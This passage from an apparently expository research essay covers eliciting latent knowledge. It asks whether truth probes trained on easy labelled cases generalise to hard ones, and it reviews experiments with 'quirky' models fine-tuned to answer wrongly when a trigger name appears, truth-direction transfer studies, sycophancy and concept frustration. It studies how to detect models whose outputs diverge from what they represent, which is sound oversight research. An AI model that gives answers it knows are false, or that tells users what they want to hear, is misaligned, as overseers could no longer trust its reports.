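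A more ambitious argument is that probably no automatic method can find *c* from labels on easy cases while guaranteeing that it never gives a false yes and always gives at least one correct yes outside the cases it learned from. If both guarantees held at every step, one could keep adding the new case to the labels and running the method again. This would eventually cover all cases, including those where the meaning of a word depends on what people care about. For example, a mirror-image diamond is as good as the original, but a dog mirrored down to its molecules would starve because it could not live on any food on Earth. Labels for ordinary dogs do not settle whether "healthy" applies to the mirrored dog, and a finite set of narrow labels does not seem to contain the information needed to decide such cases.

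This argument is not a proof, because the process may stop once only unclear cases remain. That might be enough for the vault, since in many cases the diamond is unambiguously gone even though people cannot see that it is, and a planner could avoid plans that lead to unclear cases. The argument is therefore much weaker against the modest extension needed for the vault than against extending a concept without limit.

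### Concepts that people and networks might share

The hopeful view is that the translation is usually short. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so very different learners tend to arrive at the same ones. A diamond keeps its shape and moves as a unit, so one variable for its position summarises the positions of a huge number of atoms. Any learner with limited capacity would benefit from such a variable. If the hypothesis is right, a few labels may be enough to pick out a variable the network already has.

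*Translating between Latent Spaces* includes a small experiment that bears on this. The researchers trained a smaller and a larger VAE on pictures of clothing, then looked for a direction for shoe height in each by making a shoe two pixels taller and taking the difference between its codes before and after the change. Moving along this direction changed roughly the height alone in the smaller model, but in the larger one it also made the shoe brighter, and brief attempts to separate the two effects failed. Both models therefore represented shoe height, but the larger one did not represent it more cleanly. The test used only a few shoes, and the researchers treat the hypothesis as an assumption worth exploring rather than a result.

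Even strong agreement between networks would not solve the vault problem. Networks trained on similar data may converge on a concept because the data favour it, whether or not it is a human concept. What people would believe may also be a natural concept, especially for a network trained on text that people wrote. The labels would then have to distinguish between two natural concepts, truth and human belief, that coincide in every case people can check.

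### Readouts trained on easy cases and tested on hard ones

Experiments can partly answer whether training makes the right choice in practice. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. This produced 96 models that answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when "Bob" does. In the addition task, the models accept 77 as the sum of 31 and 46 when the prompt names Alice. When it names Bob, they accept 87, the true sum with its first digit raised by one.

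The hardest test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applies it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. For Alice, the correct answer and the answer the model will give are the same, so the labels don't determine which of the two the probe learns to track. For Bob they differ, and probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer.

Mallen and colleagues measure success as a share of the gap between two reference probes:

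$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of one trained on correct answers with Alice. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on. If the floor were 0.5 and the ceiling 0.9, recovering 75 per cent would mean an AUC of 0.80. A separate detector, trained without examples of the mistakes, flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUC of 0.95.

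These results are encouraging because training produced the right reading even though the labels allowed two. But the fine-tuning changed the models' weights only slightly, so whatever representation of truth they had before probably survived. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules. In one task, he judges whether two sentences contradict each other by looking for words like "not". The experiments did not test whether a probe would track the truth or the conclusion of a person misled by good evidence.

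Later tests give a more mixed picture. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), researchers trained truth probes for different tasks on the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe worked on another task only if it pointed in a similar direction to that task's own probe, and most pairs did not. The paper calls these directions nearly orthogonal, although its threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees.

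*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B, where probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the others. A probe trained on a kind of lying called "expectation inverted" had an AUC of only about 0.28 on the five types, which means it ranked the false statement above the true one in 72 per cent of comparisons. Training on all the data sets together gave high scores on every one, so there is a direction that follows truth across all of them, but a probe trained on labels from one kind of case may not find it. Probes also transferred better between the five types and sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, in base models than in models tuned for chat.

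*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple factual tasks transferred well to other simple tasks but poorly to harder ones, in all five prompt settings. Poor transfer can have two causes. On one of the harder tasks, a probe trained directly on the task reached an AUC of about 1.0, so the information was there and the probes from easier tasks missed it. On another, even a directly trained probe reached only about 0.8. The model may not have worked out the answer reliably on that task, in which case no probe could have recovered it.

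Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test data are too easy. These data often contain no feature more prominent than truth, have balanced training sets, and include only questions to which the model can give a well-defined answer. When Canavan and colleagues built data sets that lacked each of these properties, no method performed reliably on any of them, and combining methods helped only partly.

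*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) raises the concern that a truth probe may follow whatever correlates with truth in its training data, such as whether a belief is commonly held. Developers who train a variable for truth can test for this with true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept. A variable that follows common belief will get both kinds wrong. The test covers only mistakes that somebody has since corrected, but it is stricter than one that only uses longer sums or more obscure facts.

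### Concepts that people lack

Everyone in the vault example has the concept "diamond", but if a network relies on a concept for which people have no word, nobody can label it. Schut and colleagues dealt with this by teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters instead of teaching human concepts to the network. They first discarded concepts that another network could not learn from examples, so the grandmasters' improvement does not show that machine concepts are teachable in general. Chess also makes it easy to check what someone has learned, because a researcher can compare a player's moves in new positions with AlphaZero's, even if nobody can put the concept into words.

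A designer first has to notice that a concept is missing. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for signs of this in the relations between the concepts people already have. In their example, people who believe the Earth is flat navigate by their distances from the North and South Poles and expect one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But someone who goes down into the Earth gets closer to both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

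Their measure compares the directions that a concept bottleneck model uses for its named concepts with the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activity. A feature *j* frustrates two named concepts *r* and *l* if

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{sim}(r,l)\big) \neq \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{sim}(r,j)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(l,j)\big)$$

The two distances have a negative similarity. If their similarities to depth are −0.6 and −0.5, the product is +0.30, which has the opposite sign, so the strength of the frustration is 0.30. The score for a pair is the strength of its most frustrating feature. The similarity measure gives more weight to directions that affect an ordinary classifier's answer, especially near its decision boundary. In simulations, this weighted version detected frustration, but plain cosine similarity did not.

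A missing concept does the most damage when it opposes the known ones. Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever the sum of a known and an unknown concept is positive, and both are normally distributed with variance 1. According to Parisini and colleagues' formula, the best classifier that uses only the known concept is right 83 per cent of the time if the two concepts have a correlation of 0.5, but only 67 per cent if the correlation is −0.5. In 600 synthetic data sets, this opposition, called frustration, lowered the accuracy of bottleneck models and distorted the relations between their named variables. An unrestricted network did equally well whether the unknown concepts opposed the known ones or reinforced them.

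The researchers also tried two real tasks. For sarcasm in news headlines, the named concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment. For telling gulls from terns, the named concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the two named concepts fell when the researchers added the third. The evidence is thin, with a p-value of 0.0488 in each case, and the researchers chose each missing concept because they already knew it would cause frustration.

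The score is also hard to interpret on its own. Up to half of all random features would contradict any given pair of concepts, so a large dictionary will almost always contain some that do. A high score is best treated as a reason to examine the inputs that most activate the frustrating feature. A person then has to recognise what those inputs have in common before labelling the feature.
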